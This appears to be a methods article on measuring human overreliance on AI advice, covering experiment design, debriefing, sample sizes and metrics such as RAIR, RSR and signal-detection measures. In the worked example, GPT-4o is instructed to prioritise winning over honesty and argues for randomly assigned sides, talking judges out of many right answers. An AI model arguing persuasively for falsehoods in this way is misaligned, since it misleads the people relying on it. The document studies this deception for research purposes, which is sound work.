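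The same experiment shows how the answer options can hide the effect of wrong advice. Of the 150 participants, 25 adopted the AI's wrong assessment, only 58 ended up with the right one, and 67 chose "medium", an option between a high and a low probability of guilt. Counting only full acceptance would suggest very little overreliance because it would leave out the participants who chose "medium".

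In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and gave their own ratings of the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the judgment-first group gave an average rating of 18.1 before seeing the advice, compared with 28.2 in the advice-first group. Again, this difference did not carry over to the step where people confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. At least one wrong assessment was adopted by 21.1% of the judgment-first group and 24.2% of the advice-first group.

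Other experiments have had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. In their first experiment, without time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start gave the same answer as the AI on 51% of the puzzles where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 37% for people who answered alone first. In their second experiment, the difference between these two designs was significant only under time pressure. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* compared the two designs in a deepfake detection task and found that the timing of the advice did not affect performance.

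An acceptance rate from a sequential experiment may therefore underestimate acceptance in a workplace where the advice appears immediately. To apply the result to such a workplace, it makes sense to randomly assign some participants to a concurrent version with the same items. The sequential version also takes longer. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without time pressure took an average of 65 seconds per puzzle when they answered alone before seeing the recommendation and 48 seconds when they saw it from the start.

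People may change their answers just because they are asked twice. An experimenter can measure this by asking for a second judgment on a few items without showing any advice, then comparing how often people change their answers with and without advice.

### The group without advice

A group without advice shows how often people would get each item wrong on their own. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten images the AI got wrong, while participants without it misclassified 0.69. The AI's advice therefore accounted for only about 1.5 of the 2.21 errors.

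A sequential experiment may still need this group, even though participants judge each item before seeing advice on it. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answers, and advice on earlier items may affect their first answers on later ones.

In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people classified 60 images with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. The group that had used the AI misclassified 18% of the later images with the 40/60 ratio, compared with 5% in the group that never had it. Both groups also saw five ambiguous images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the AI had never given a recommendation. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these the way the AI's earlier bias would have, compared with 2.15 in the other group. They seem to have learned the AI's mistake as a rule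 and applied it to new cases.

The third experiment shows how this affects a study in which participants serve as their own controls. Every participant did one phase with the AI and one without, in either order. The figures are the share of 40/60 images that they misclassified.

| Order of phases | Without the AI | With the AI | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI first | 7% | 37% | 30 points |
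| With the AI first | 33% | 37% | 4 points |

A researcher who tested everyone with the AI first would have concluded that it did almost no harm. Averaging the two orders, a common way to balance a study, would give an effect of 17 points, only a little more than half the effect among people whose baseline was measured before they used the AI.

The AI in this experiment always made the same kind of mistake, so the mistake was easy to learn. Unrelated errors spread over different items should have less lasting effect. Other habits, such as working speed, can also carry over. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, each participant worked both with and without time pressure, and people who had experienced time pressure kept working fast after the timers were removed. The researchers therefore assigned each person to only one condition in the second experiment.

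Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested the same people with and without AI, alternating blocks of 48 images with AI and 16 without. This is efficient because differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. Feedback after every image may also have limited the lasting effect of the AI's mistakes. Where such carry-over is likely, separate groups are safer. If the same people must do both parts, they can do the unaided part first, although practice may then improve their performance in the part with advice.

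The group without advice can be smaller than the others if it serves mainly as a baseline. Shaw and Nave had 121 participants without AI and 238 with it. Swaroop and colleagues put half as many people in the group without AI as in each group with it.

### Doubt, confidence and time

Evaluators who have to choose an answer may follow the advice only because they don't know the answer themselves. An "I don't know" option separates them from people who are convinced by the advice. It also shows whether access to AI makes people decline to answer less often, which a forced choice would hide. In the first experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%.

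The experimenter has to decide in advance how to count "I don't know" responses. Someone who changes from a right answer to "I don't know" after wrong advice has not accepted the advice, but it has still made their answer worse. Reporting the shares of right answers, adopted errors and "I don't know" separately avoids forcing such cases into either of the other two categories. An "I don't know" button is simpler than a free-text box. Marcoccia and colleagues sorted typed answers by hand, counting blanks and random typing as declining to answer, but not hesitant guesses such as "green?". They tried to check their sorting with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but found both too unreliable.

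Confidence ratings help explain who follows advice. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, each one-point drop in confidence on a 100-point scale raised the chance that people changed their decision by about half a percentage point. But asking about confidence may affect the answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a rating after every question, people without AI and without money at stake declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 32% in the next experiment, which had no ratings. The researchers suspect the ratings encouraged people to guess. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think rating confidence makes people deliberate, which would reduce overreliance. In their first two experiments, Shaw and Nave avoided interrupting people by asking for one overall rating at the end.

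Recording how long people take is easy and doesn't affect their behaviour, but the times are ambiguous. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, but also less likely to adopt right advice when their own answer was wrong. Longer times therefore went with more independence from the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

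If evaluators can look things up, the experimenter should record when they do. Marcoccia and colleagues could not tell whether people who rejected the AI's answer had checked it elsewhere or just distrusted it. If advice appears only on request, the experimenter should also record who asked for it. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the AI chat on only about half of the trials where it was available, so they could not have been following its advice on the rest.

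### Consent and debriefing

Participants in these experiments usually don't know that the errors are deliberate, and often don't know that the AI is fictitious. If they did, they would look for the errors, and the experiment would no longer measure overreliance. An honest consent form can still say that participants will work with an AI system that may make mistakes, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end.

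Vicente and Matute obtained approval from an ethics board and informed consent from every participant. They also invented the disease, the patients and the tissue images, partly for ethical reasons. As a result, no participant left with a false belief about a real disease. Experiments that use real medical or factual questions don't have this safeguard, so debriefing matters more in them.

Agudo and colleagues told participants the study's true purpose afterward, and Shaw and Nave also debriefed theirs. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that telling participants only that some of the advice was wrong may not be enough. Their participants kept making the AI's mistakes when they no longer had its help, even though many had noticed that it made errors. It would be better to list each piece of wrong advice with the correct answer. Before revealing anything, the experimenter can ask whether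 participants suspected that the errors were planted, and later check whether those who did behaved differently.

Tying payment to accuracy may be unfair, because the experimenter gives people wrong answers and then penalises them for using those answers. In the paid conditions of Marcoccia and colleagues, someone who got all six questions wrong would lose 60 cents under the stated rule, more than the base payment of £0.30. One solution is to pay everyone the full bonus after the debriefing.

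### How many people

Suppose each participant judges 20 items and gets wrong advice on five of them. If people are right 55% of the time on their own, as in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, their first judgment will be right on an average of 2.75 of those five trials. Only these trials can show someone giving up a right answer for a wrong one. By chance, about 13% of participants would have one such trial or none, so the experiment would provide very little information about any individual.

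A hundred participants would provide 275 of these trials, but they contain less information than 275 trials from different people, because someone who follows wrong advice once is likely to do so again. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely in the second half of a session from how they behaved in the first. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of usable trials per person and *r* is the correlation between trials from the same person. Here *m* is 2.75, so if *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 1.75 × 0.2 = 1.35, and the 275 trials are equivalent to about 204 independent ones. An estimate that participants abandoned half of their right answers would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

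Comparing two groups takes more people. If evaluators abandon about half of their right answers after wrong advice, the experimenter needs about 392 independent trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Under the same assumptions, the number of people needed depends on the share of wrong advice as follows.

| Share of wrong advice in 20 items | Wrong-advice trials per person | Trials that start from a right judgment | People per group |
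|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 5.5 | 136 |
| A quarter | 5 | 2.75 | 193 |
| A tenth | 2 | 1.1 | 364 |

Making half the advice wrong instead of a quarter doubles the usable trials but reduces the number of people needed across two groups by only about 30%, from 386 to 272, because each additional trial from the same person adds less information. This weakens the case for making half the advice wrong. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, often in more than two groups, so many of them could easily have missed a difference of this size.

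If everyone sees the same five errors, the result depends heavily on those five. Suppose acceptance varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An average over five items would then have a standard error of nearly 7 points as an estimate for errors of that kind in general. Only adding items, not participants, would reduce it. This is less of a problem when comparing two groups on the same items, since a particularly convincing error affects both.

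Researchers usually deal with both kinds of repetition in a mixed-effects model. For a yes-or-no outcome such as whether someone accepted wrong advice, the model can take this form:

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + effect of the condition + person's tendency + item's tendency

The model includes a tendency for each person and each item because some people are generally more accepting of advice and some errors are more convincing. Shaw and Nave used a model of this type, as did *Raising the Stakes*. An analysis that treats every trial as independent will often give margins of error that are too small, making chance differences look real.

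The simple correction above ignores differences between items, so simulation is a better way to plan a real experiment. The experimenter generates artificial data in which people and items vary by plausible amounts, runs the planned analysis on it, and repeats this many times to see how often the analysis detects the effect. Pesenti and colleagues used simulation to find that 330 people judging 40 images each would give them an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect.

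Analysing each trial is also better than reducing each person to a single yes or no. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues counted people as compliant if they accepted at least one of three wrong assessments. If each person had an independent 10% chance of accepting each error, 27% of people would count as compliant. With five errors, 41% would, even though the chance of accepting each one had not changed.

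Finally, the rule for excluding careless participants must not also exclude those who overrely on the AI. When half the advice is wrong, someone who follows all of it gets half the answers right, so dropping everyone who scores 50% or less would remove the most extreme cases of overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* excluded doctors whose first answers, given before they saw the advice, were little better than guessing. Such a rule catches careless participants without excluding anyone for following the AI.

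## Calculating overreliance from the counts

Most measures of overreliance are fractions calculated from the same few counts. They differ in which trials they include and what they divide by, so one experiment can produce very different percentages.

### The worked example

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The correct answers came from scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

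In each session, called a consultancy, the judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for "true" or "false", which the researchers had assigned at random. The judge replied in writing over three rounds and then answered again. GPT-4o could cite web sources, including unreliable ones, and its instructions were to put winning above absolute honesty. Judges could not consult the sources themselves, so they could rely only on their own knowledge and the quality of the argument.

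The judges completed 448 usable sessions. For each of the four combinations of first judgment and advice, the paper reports the number of sessions and the percentage that ended with a right answer. Multiplying the two gives the number of right answers. For example, 89.6% of 135 sessions is 121.

| First judgment | Adviser's side | Sessions | Finally right | Finally wrong | Final judgment matches adviser |
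|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 121 (89.6%) | 14 | 121 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 17 (18.9%) | 73 | 73 |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 62 (74.7%) | 21 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 69 (49.3%) | 71 | 71 |

### Agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final judgments that match the advice ÷ all final judgments

The agreement fraction here is (121 + 73 + 62 + 71) ÷ 448 = 327 ÷ 448, or 73.0%. It combines agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice, so it can change even if judges respond to each kind of advice as before. If the adviser had been right in 90% of sessions and judges had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, the agreement fraction would have been about 82%.

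Splitting the sessions by whether the adviser was right solves that problem:

agreement when the AI is wrong = (73 + 71) ÷ (90 + 140) = 144 ÷ 230 = 62.6%

agreement when the AI is right = (121 + 62) ÷ (135 + 83) = 183 ÷ 218 = 83.9%

Some papers report the opposite of the first figure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls it "corrective overriding", the share of wrong advice that people overrode.

The 62.6% figure overstates the adviser's influence. Of the 144 judges who ended up agreeing with wrong advice, 73 had held the wrong view before the adviser gave any advice. Many of them would surely have been wrong without it. The judges' first answers already matched the adviser's wrong side in 90 of the 230 sessions (39.1%).

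### Changes of mind

To isolate the adviser's influence, researchers look at the sessions where the judge and the adviser disagreed at first. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write out the formulas for several such measures, which they used in an experiment where 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. The switch rate, which they call the switch fraction, is:

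switch rate = switches to the adviser's answer ÷ all initial disagreements = (62 + 71) ÷ (83 + 140) = 133 ÷ 223 = 59.6%

Like the agreement fraction, it combines good and bad outcomes. Of the 133 switches, 62 were from a wrong answer to a right one and 71 from a right answer to a wrong one.

Some switches may have had little to do with the adviser's arguments. When the adviser supported the judge's first answer, the judge still switched to the other side in 31 of 225 sessions (14 + 17), or 13.8%. Some of these judges may have found the argument for their own view surprisingly weak. Others may have changed their minds because they had thought about the claim for longer. Judges in the sessions that began with a disagreement could have switched for that reason too.

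Accuracy after initial disagreement is the share of the same 223 sessions that ended with a right answer:

(62 + 69) ÷ 223 = 131 ÷ 223 = 58.7%

The numerator must include only sessions that began with a disagreement, because dividing all 269 right answers by 223 would give an impossible 121%. This measure takes correctness into account, but it combines two failures, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. It also depends on how often the adviser was wrong.

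Schemmer and colleagues keep the two failures apart with a pair of measures:

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ sessions where the judge was first wrong and the advice right = 62 ÷ 83 = 74.7%

RSR = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ sessions where the judge was first right and the advice wrong = 69 ÷ 140 = 49.3%

When the adviser argued against judges' answers, it corrected about three-quarters of the wrong ones but also talked judges out of about half of the right ones.

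Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw advice without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%). They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all and almost unable to tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

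RSR also doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. Someone who guesses on a true-or-false question will be right half the time, and giving up that guess after hearing an argument isn't obviously a mistake. Confidence ratings help separate the two. In the consultancy sessions, judges whose confidence was 40 or lower abandoned 40.7% of their right first answers, but even judges whose confidence was 70 or higher abandoned 26.7%. These figures include sessions where the adviser was right.

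When questions have more than two options, researchers must also decide how to count a switch to a wrong answer that the AI didn't recommend. Suppose the right answer is A, the AI recommends B, and the evaluator moves from A to C. Under the definitions He and colleagues use, this counts as relying on the AI because the evaluator went from right to wrong after wrong advice. But the evaluator did not adopt the AI's answer, so it would be clearer to count such cases separately.

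### Loss of accuracy

A different approach is to ask how much worse people do with wrong advice than without any:

loss of accuracy = unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice, on the same items

Rahman and colleagues had no group without advice, but the judges' first answers can serve as the baseline. In the 230 sessions with wrong advice, 140 judges were right at first (60.9%) and 86 were right at the end (37.4%), a loss of 23.5 percentage points. In the 218 sessions with right advice, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.9%, a gain of 22.0 points. Because the adviser was wrong about half the time, the loss and gain nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The overall figures alone could therefore suggest that the adviser had hardly affected anyone.

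This measure doesn't require recording a first judgment, as long as a separate group answers the same items without advice. Marcoccia and colleagues used such a group in their study, in which the AI was wrong about nearly every film question. In their second experiment, access to the AI lowered the share of right answers by 17.6 percentage points among people who were not paid for accuracy. Paying for accuracy did not significantly change this drop. Participants could choose whether to ask the AI, so the figure is the average effect of having it available. The effect on those who read its answers was probably larger.

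The loss is a net figure. In the COVID-19 study, 71 answers changed from right to wrong after wrong advice and 17 changed from wrong to right, which gives 54 fewer right answers out of 230. The loss therefore understates the harm, because it subtracts the 17 judges who corrected themselves.

Experimenters can also use a separate unaided group to estimate a rough minimum for how often wrong advice leads people to abandon right answers, by dividing the loss of accuracy by the unaided accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, this gives 23.5 ÷ 60.9 = 39%. The true figure, known from the first judgments, is 71 ÷ 140 = 51%. The estimate is lower because 17 corrections offset some of the 71 abandoned right answers.

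### Several meanings of "overreliance"

Researchers use the word overreliance for several of these fractions. Some, including Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, mean any agreement with wrong advice, and others mean only the right answers that people abandon. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides changes from right to wrong by all initial disagreements, including those where the advice was right. With the consultancy counts, these definitions give:

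| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 144 ÷ 230 | 62.6% |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 71 ÷ 140 | 50.7% |
| Right answers abandoned, as a share of all initial disagreements | 71 ÷ 223 | 31.8% |

An author could truthfully report that overreliance in this study was 63%, 51% or 32%. The 32% figure would be lower if the adviser were right more often, because the denominator would include more disagreements in which overreliance was impossible.

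Experiments differ in which measures they report. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure called overreliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Eight used the agreement fraction and eight the switch rate. A paper that publishes the counts for all four combinations, as Rahman and colleagues do, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### Comparison with two-sided debate

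Rahman and colleagues also tested three-round debates between two copies of GPT-4o. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, whereas it fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among mainstream judges, the share of sessions in which the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one was 8.6% with debate and 22.9% with consultancy.

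The judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign judges to the two methods. They ran the debates later with 51 of the same 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasoning, who were also more practised by then. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, which suggests they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at judging arguments. Some of the 10-point advantage could come from this selection.

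The size of the advantage also depends on the single adviser being wrong half the time. Judges were right in 83.9% of sessions with right advice and 37.4% with wrong advice. If those rates held, judges whose adviser was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than the 70.1% they reached with debate. The comparison is therefore most relevant when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest or competent. It does not show that debate beats advice from an AI that is usually right.

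The researchers repeated the test with AI models as judges. Models given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy with debate, while GPT-4o without such a persona reached 69.8%, about the same as the humans. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge.

### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

RSR and RAIR often move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 experiment, found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. This would be expected if the examples made people more willing to accept any advice. A useful remedy would have to improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

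Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two things. It treats acceptance of right advice as a "hit" and acceptance of wrong advice as a "false alarm". It then converts each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, and a rate of 84% has a z-score of about 1. Two numbers follow:

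d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The measure d′, pronounced "d-prime", is how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is zero when they accept both equally often. The criterion is how readily they accept advice, whether right or wrong. It is negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

In the COVID-19 study, the hit rate is 83.9% and the false-alarm rate 62.6%:

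d′ = 0.99 − 0.32 = 0.67

criterion = −½ × (0.99 + 0.32) = −0.66

A judge with the same d′ but no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 63% of correct advice and 37% of wrong advice, and so would still be right only about 63% of the time.

Before the adviser argued, judges already agreed with its side in 61.9% of the sessions where it was right and 39.1% of those where it was wrong. The same calculation on these first answers gives a d′ of 0.58 and a criterion of about −0.01. Three rounds of discussion moved the criterion a long way towards acceptance but raised d′ by only 0.09. Treating the sessions as independent gives the final d′ a margin of error of about ±0.26, but the real margin is wider because each judge did several sessions. There is therefore no good evidence that the discussion made judges better at telling right advice from wrong advice.

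*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection only to cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The hit rate is the RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. The paper combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. The published averages from the three studies compare as follows.

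| Initial disagreements only | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 74.7% | 50.7% | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | +0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 0.23 | +0.40 |

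People in all three studies were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but only the COVID-19 judges leaned towards accepting the advice. One group can therefore overrely on AI while another ignores it, even if both are similarly able to tell right advice from wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that the COVID-19 judges faced a persuasive argument lasting three rounds, while the other studies mostly showed a prediction, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation. This is only a guess, because the tasks and participants also differed.

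For the consultancy study, leaving out the initial agreements hardly changes d′ (0.65 instead of 0.67) but halves the criterion, because much of the apparent readiness to accept advice came from judges who already agreed with the adviser.

Small samples cause a problem for signal detection. If a rater accepts all 15 correct pieces of advice and none of the five wrong ones, the rates are 100% and 0%, and their z-scores are infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains the usual solution, which is to add one half to each count and one to each total. The rates become 15.5 ÷ 16 and 0.5 ÷ 6, and d′ is about 3.2. With so few errors, the correction strongly affects the result, so an estimate for one person needs many more trials. Pooling data from people with different criteria usually makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical individual.

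The criterion measures how far an evaluator leans toward accepting or rejecting advice, but not whether that leaning is a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Whether a criterion is too lenient depends on how often the adviser is right and how harmful each kind of error is.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Consultancy result |
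|---|---|---|
| How much wrong advice ends up in final judgments? | Agreement when the AI is wrong | 62.6% |
| How often does wrong advice displace a right answer? | 1 − RSR | 50.7% |
| How often does right advice correct a wrong answer? | RAIR | 74.7% |
| How often do people give way when the adviser disagrees? | Switch rate | 59.6% |
| How much less accurate are people with wrong advice? | Loss of accuracy | 23.5 points |
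| Can people tell right advice from wrong? | d′ | 0.67 |
| How ready are they to accept either kind? | Criterion | −0.66 |

The first question may matter most to someone who runs a rating project, because a wrong grade does the same damage whether the rater had already chosen it or took it from the AI. Someone testing whether an assistant misleads people needs to calculate RSR or the loss of accuracy.

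### Scores and free text

Many evaluators give scores instead of choosing between right and wrong. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (advised score − first score)

Suppose a rater gives a chatbot answer 4 out of 10, the AI suggests 8, and the rater settles on 6. The weight of advice is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5, so the rater moved halfway to the AI's score. A value of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would give 2 instead of 0.5 here.

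The formula is undefined when the first score equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. A rater who starts at 7, receives advice of 8 and changes the score to 10 has a weight of 3. Experimenters should decide in advance how to treat such cases. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy. If the correct score in the first example is 3, the rater's error grew from one point to three. Experimenters should report that change alongside the weight.

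Confidence ratings can show a similar partial influence on yes-or-no judgments. If a judge's confidence in a right answer falls from 90% to 55%, the advice has clearly had an effect, even though the judge has not switched answers. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured the average change in confidence, counting movement towards the truth as positive. For mainstream judges, it was −12.6 points with consultancy and +15.3 points with debate.

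Overreliance is harder to measure in free text because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a person can accept an AI's argument but not its recommendation, or take one part of an answer and reject the rest. They suggest measuring how many edits separate the user's draft from the final text, how similar passages are in meaning, or which individual components the user accepts. They also propose defining overreliance by outcomes, as relying on the AI and failing to reach one's goal. A drawback of this definition is that it would count someone who followed the best advice available and failed anyway, even if they would have done no better alone.

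The similarity between an AI's draft and a person's final version is a poor guide to whether the person accepted the AI's errors. One editor might keep 95% of an AI-written summary and correct its only false claim, while another rewrites every sentence and keeps the falsehood. An experimenter who planted the errors can instead check what happened to each claim. For tests in which people check AI-assisted work, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends counting how many false statements they correct and how many true statements they wrongly change.

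Say a summary contains four false statements and eight true ones, and an editor corrects three of the false statements but changes one of the true ones. With the small-sample correction, the hit rate is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 70% and the false-alarm rate is 1.5 ÷ 9 = 17%, which gives a d′ of 1.49 and a criterion of +0.22. Here a hit means correcting an error rather than accepting good advice, so the sign of the criterion has the opposite meaning. The positive value means the editor leaned towards leaving the AI's text alone.

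## Reliance curves and the benchmark for good reliance

An acceptance rate averages over a whole session, so it can't show what led people to accept or reject the advice. Two raters may each follow 60% of an AI's verdicts, one mostly when the AI has good grounds and the other roughly at random. A reliance curve distinguishes them by plotting how often people follow advice against something that might influence that choice, such as the AI's stated confidence.

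### Flat, steep and displaced curves

Suppose an AI gives verdicts on a two-option task and labels each verdict with a confidence level. The table covers only items where the rater's first judgment differed from the AI's verdict, with the same number of items at each confidence level. The first row shows how often the AI is right, and the other rows show how often each of three invented raters follows it.

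| | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Rater's final accuracy | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | | |
| Flat curve | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Steep curve | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 67% | 41% |
| Displaced curve | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 72% |

The rater with the flat curve ignores the AI's confidence, while the rater with the steep curve responds to it. Both follow the AI 60% of the time overall, but the rater with the steep curve is 15 percentage points more accurate. The displaced curve is the steep one moved one confidence level to the left. This rater also responds to confidence but starts accepting advice when confidence is still too low. A rater who rejects too much good advice would have a curve displaced to the right.

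A steep curve is good only if the quantity on the horizontal axis tracks correctness. If the AI had been equally accurate at all four levels, the rater with the steep curve would have gained nothing by attending to the levels. Models sometimes state high confidence in wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on law-school admission questions.

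It helps to draw separate reliance curves for right and wrong advice. If both rise together as the AI's stated confidence rises, people are responding to that confidence but not checking the answers any better. A gap between the curves means that people can partly tell right advice from wrong.

A reliance curve can also show reliance at different levels of AI accuracy, with a different group of people at each level. If people can judge the AI only by its record, the ideal curve is a step, because they should never follow an AI that is less accurate than they are and always follow one that is more accurate. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. Such a curve is steep across groups, but people within each group may still be poor at judging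 individual answers.

### The evaluator's own confidence

People who are unsure of their answer have more reason to take advice. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with a missing panel and eight possible answers. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence and 35.9% at the highest. The odds of adopting it fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence, and this decline was similar across the types of explanation the AI gave.

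Cohen and colleagues warn that the steep curve doesn't necessarily mean the students relied on the AI more wisely, because resisting it helps only when it is wrong. Their published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements. After seeing its answers, the students were right in 103, so they would have done slightly better by adopting the AI's answer every time. To find out where they went wrong, one would need a second line on the plot, showing how often the AI was right at each level of student confidence.

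The researchers had told students that the AI was about 76% accurate, yet it was right in only 52% of these disagreements. Some drop is normal because a person and an AI are usually both right when they agree, so leaving out the agreements removes many of the AI's successes. The researchers also chose fairly hard puzzles. The analysis was exploratory, and because nobody can assign confidence at random, the slope may partly reflect differences between students or puzzles.

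### The severity of the error

Plotting the acceptance rate against error severity shows whether people let through trivial mistakes or dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers accept half of the wrong drug doses in a set of AI-written summaries. This is much less worrying if they accept 90% of small rounding errors and 10% of tenfold overdoses than if they accept half of each.

A severe error can be hard to notice, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose that could kill a patient. If the severe errors in an experiment are also the obvious ones, the reliance curve may fall only because people notice those errors more easily. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing mild and severe errors that pilot participants find equally often.

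### Change over the session

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that some of the overreliance measured in long experiments occurs because participants get tired and stop checking. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options while seeing an AI's prediction. The tasks came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block. The researchers shuffled the blocks and the tasks within them so that a trend over time could not come from harder tasks being concentrated early or late in the experiment.

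Among people who did everything in one sitting, the fitted line for agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Time per task fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. Agreement with the AI in general also rose, so the increase was not limited to wrong predictions.

Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If tiredness caused the rise, it should have been smaller for them. Agreement with wrong predictions rose among those who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not, but there were only about a dozen people in each condition. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the blocks may not have made the task less tiring. The experiment can't separate fatigue from growing trust in the AI. Still, it gives experimenters a practical reason to spread wrong advice evenly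 over a session, since they would probably measure more overreliance if they put it all near the end than if they put it near the start.

### How accurate people can be at a given level of reliance

We can't predict people's accuracy well from how often they follow an AI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked people to approve or reject 12 loan applications with advice from an AI that was right on eight. Two participants could each follow the AI on eight applications, or 66.7% of the time, and get very different scores. One who follows all eight correct recommendations and overrides the four wrong ones would score 100%, while one who follows the four wrong recommendations and only four of the correct ones would score 33.3%.

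To derive the general range, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of all advice that people follow, and *c* the share of all items on which the advice is right and people follow it.

1. People follow wrong advice on *r* − *c* of the items.
2. Wrong advice makes up 1 − *a* of the items, so they reject wrong advice on 1 − *a* − (*r* − *c*).
3. With two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Final accuracy is therefore *c* + 1 − *a* − (*r* − *c*), or 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*c*.
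4. The largest possible *c* is the smaller of *r* and *a*. The smallest is *r* − (1 − *a*), or zero if that is negative.

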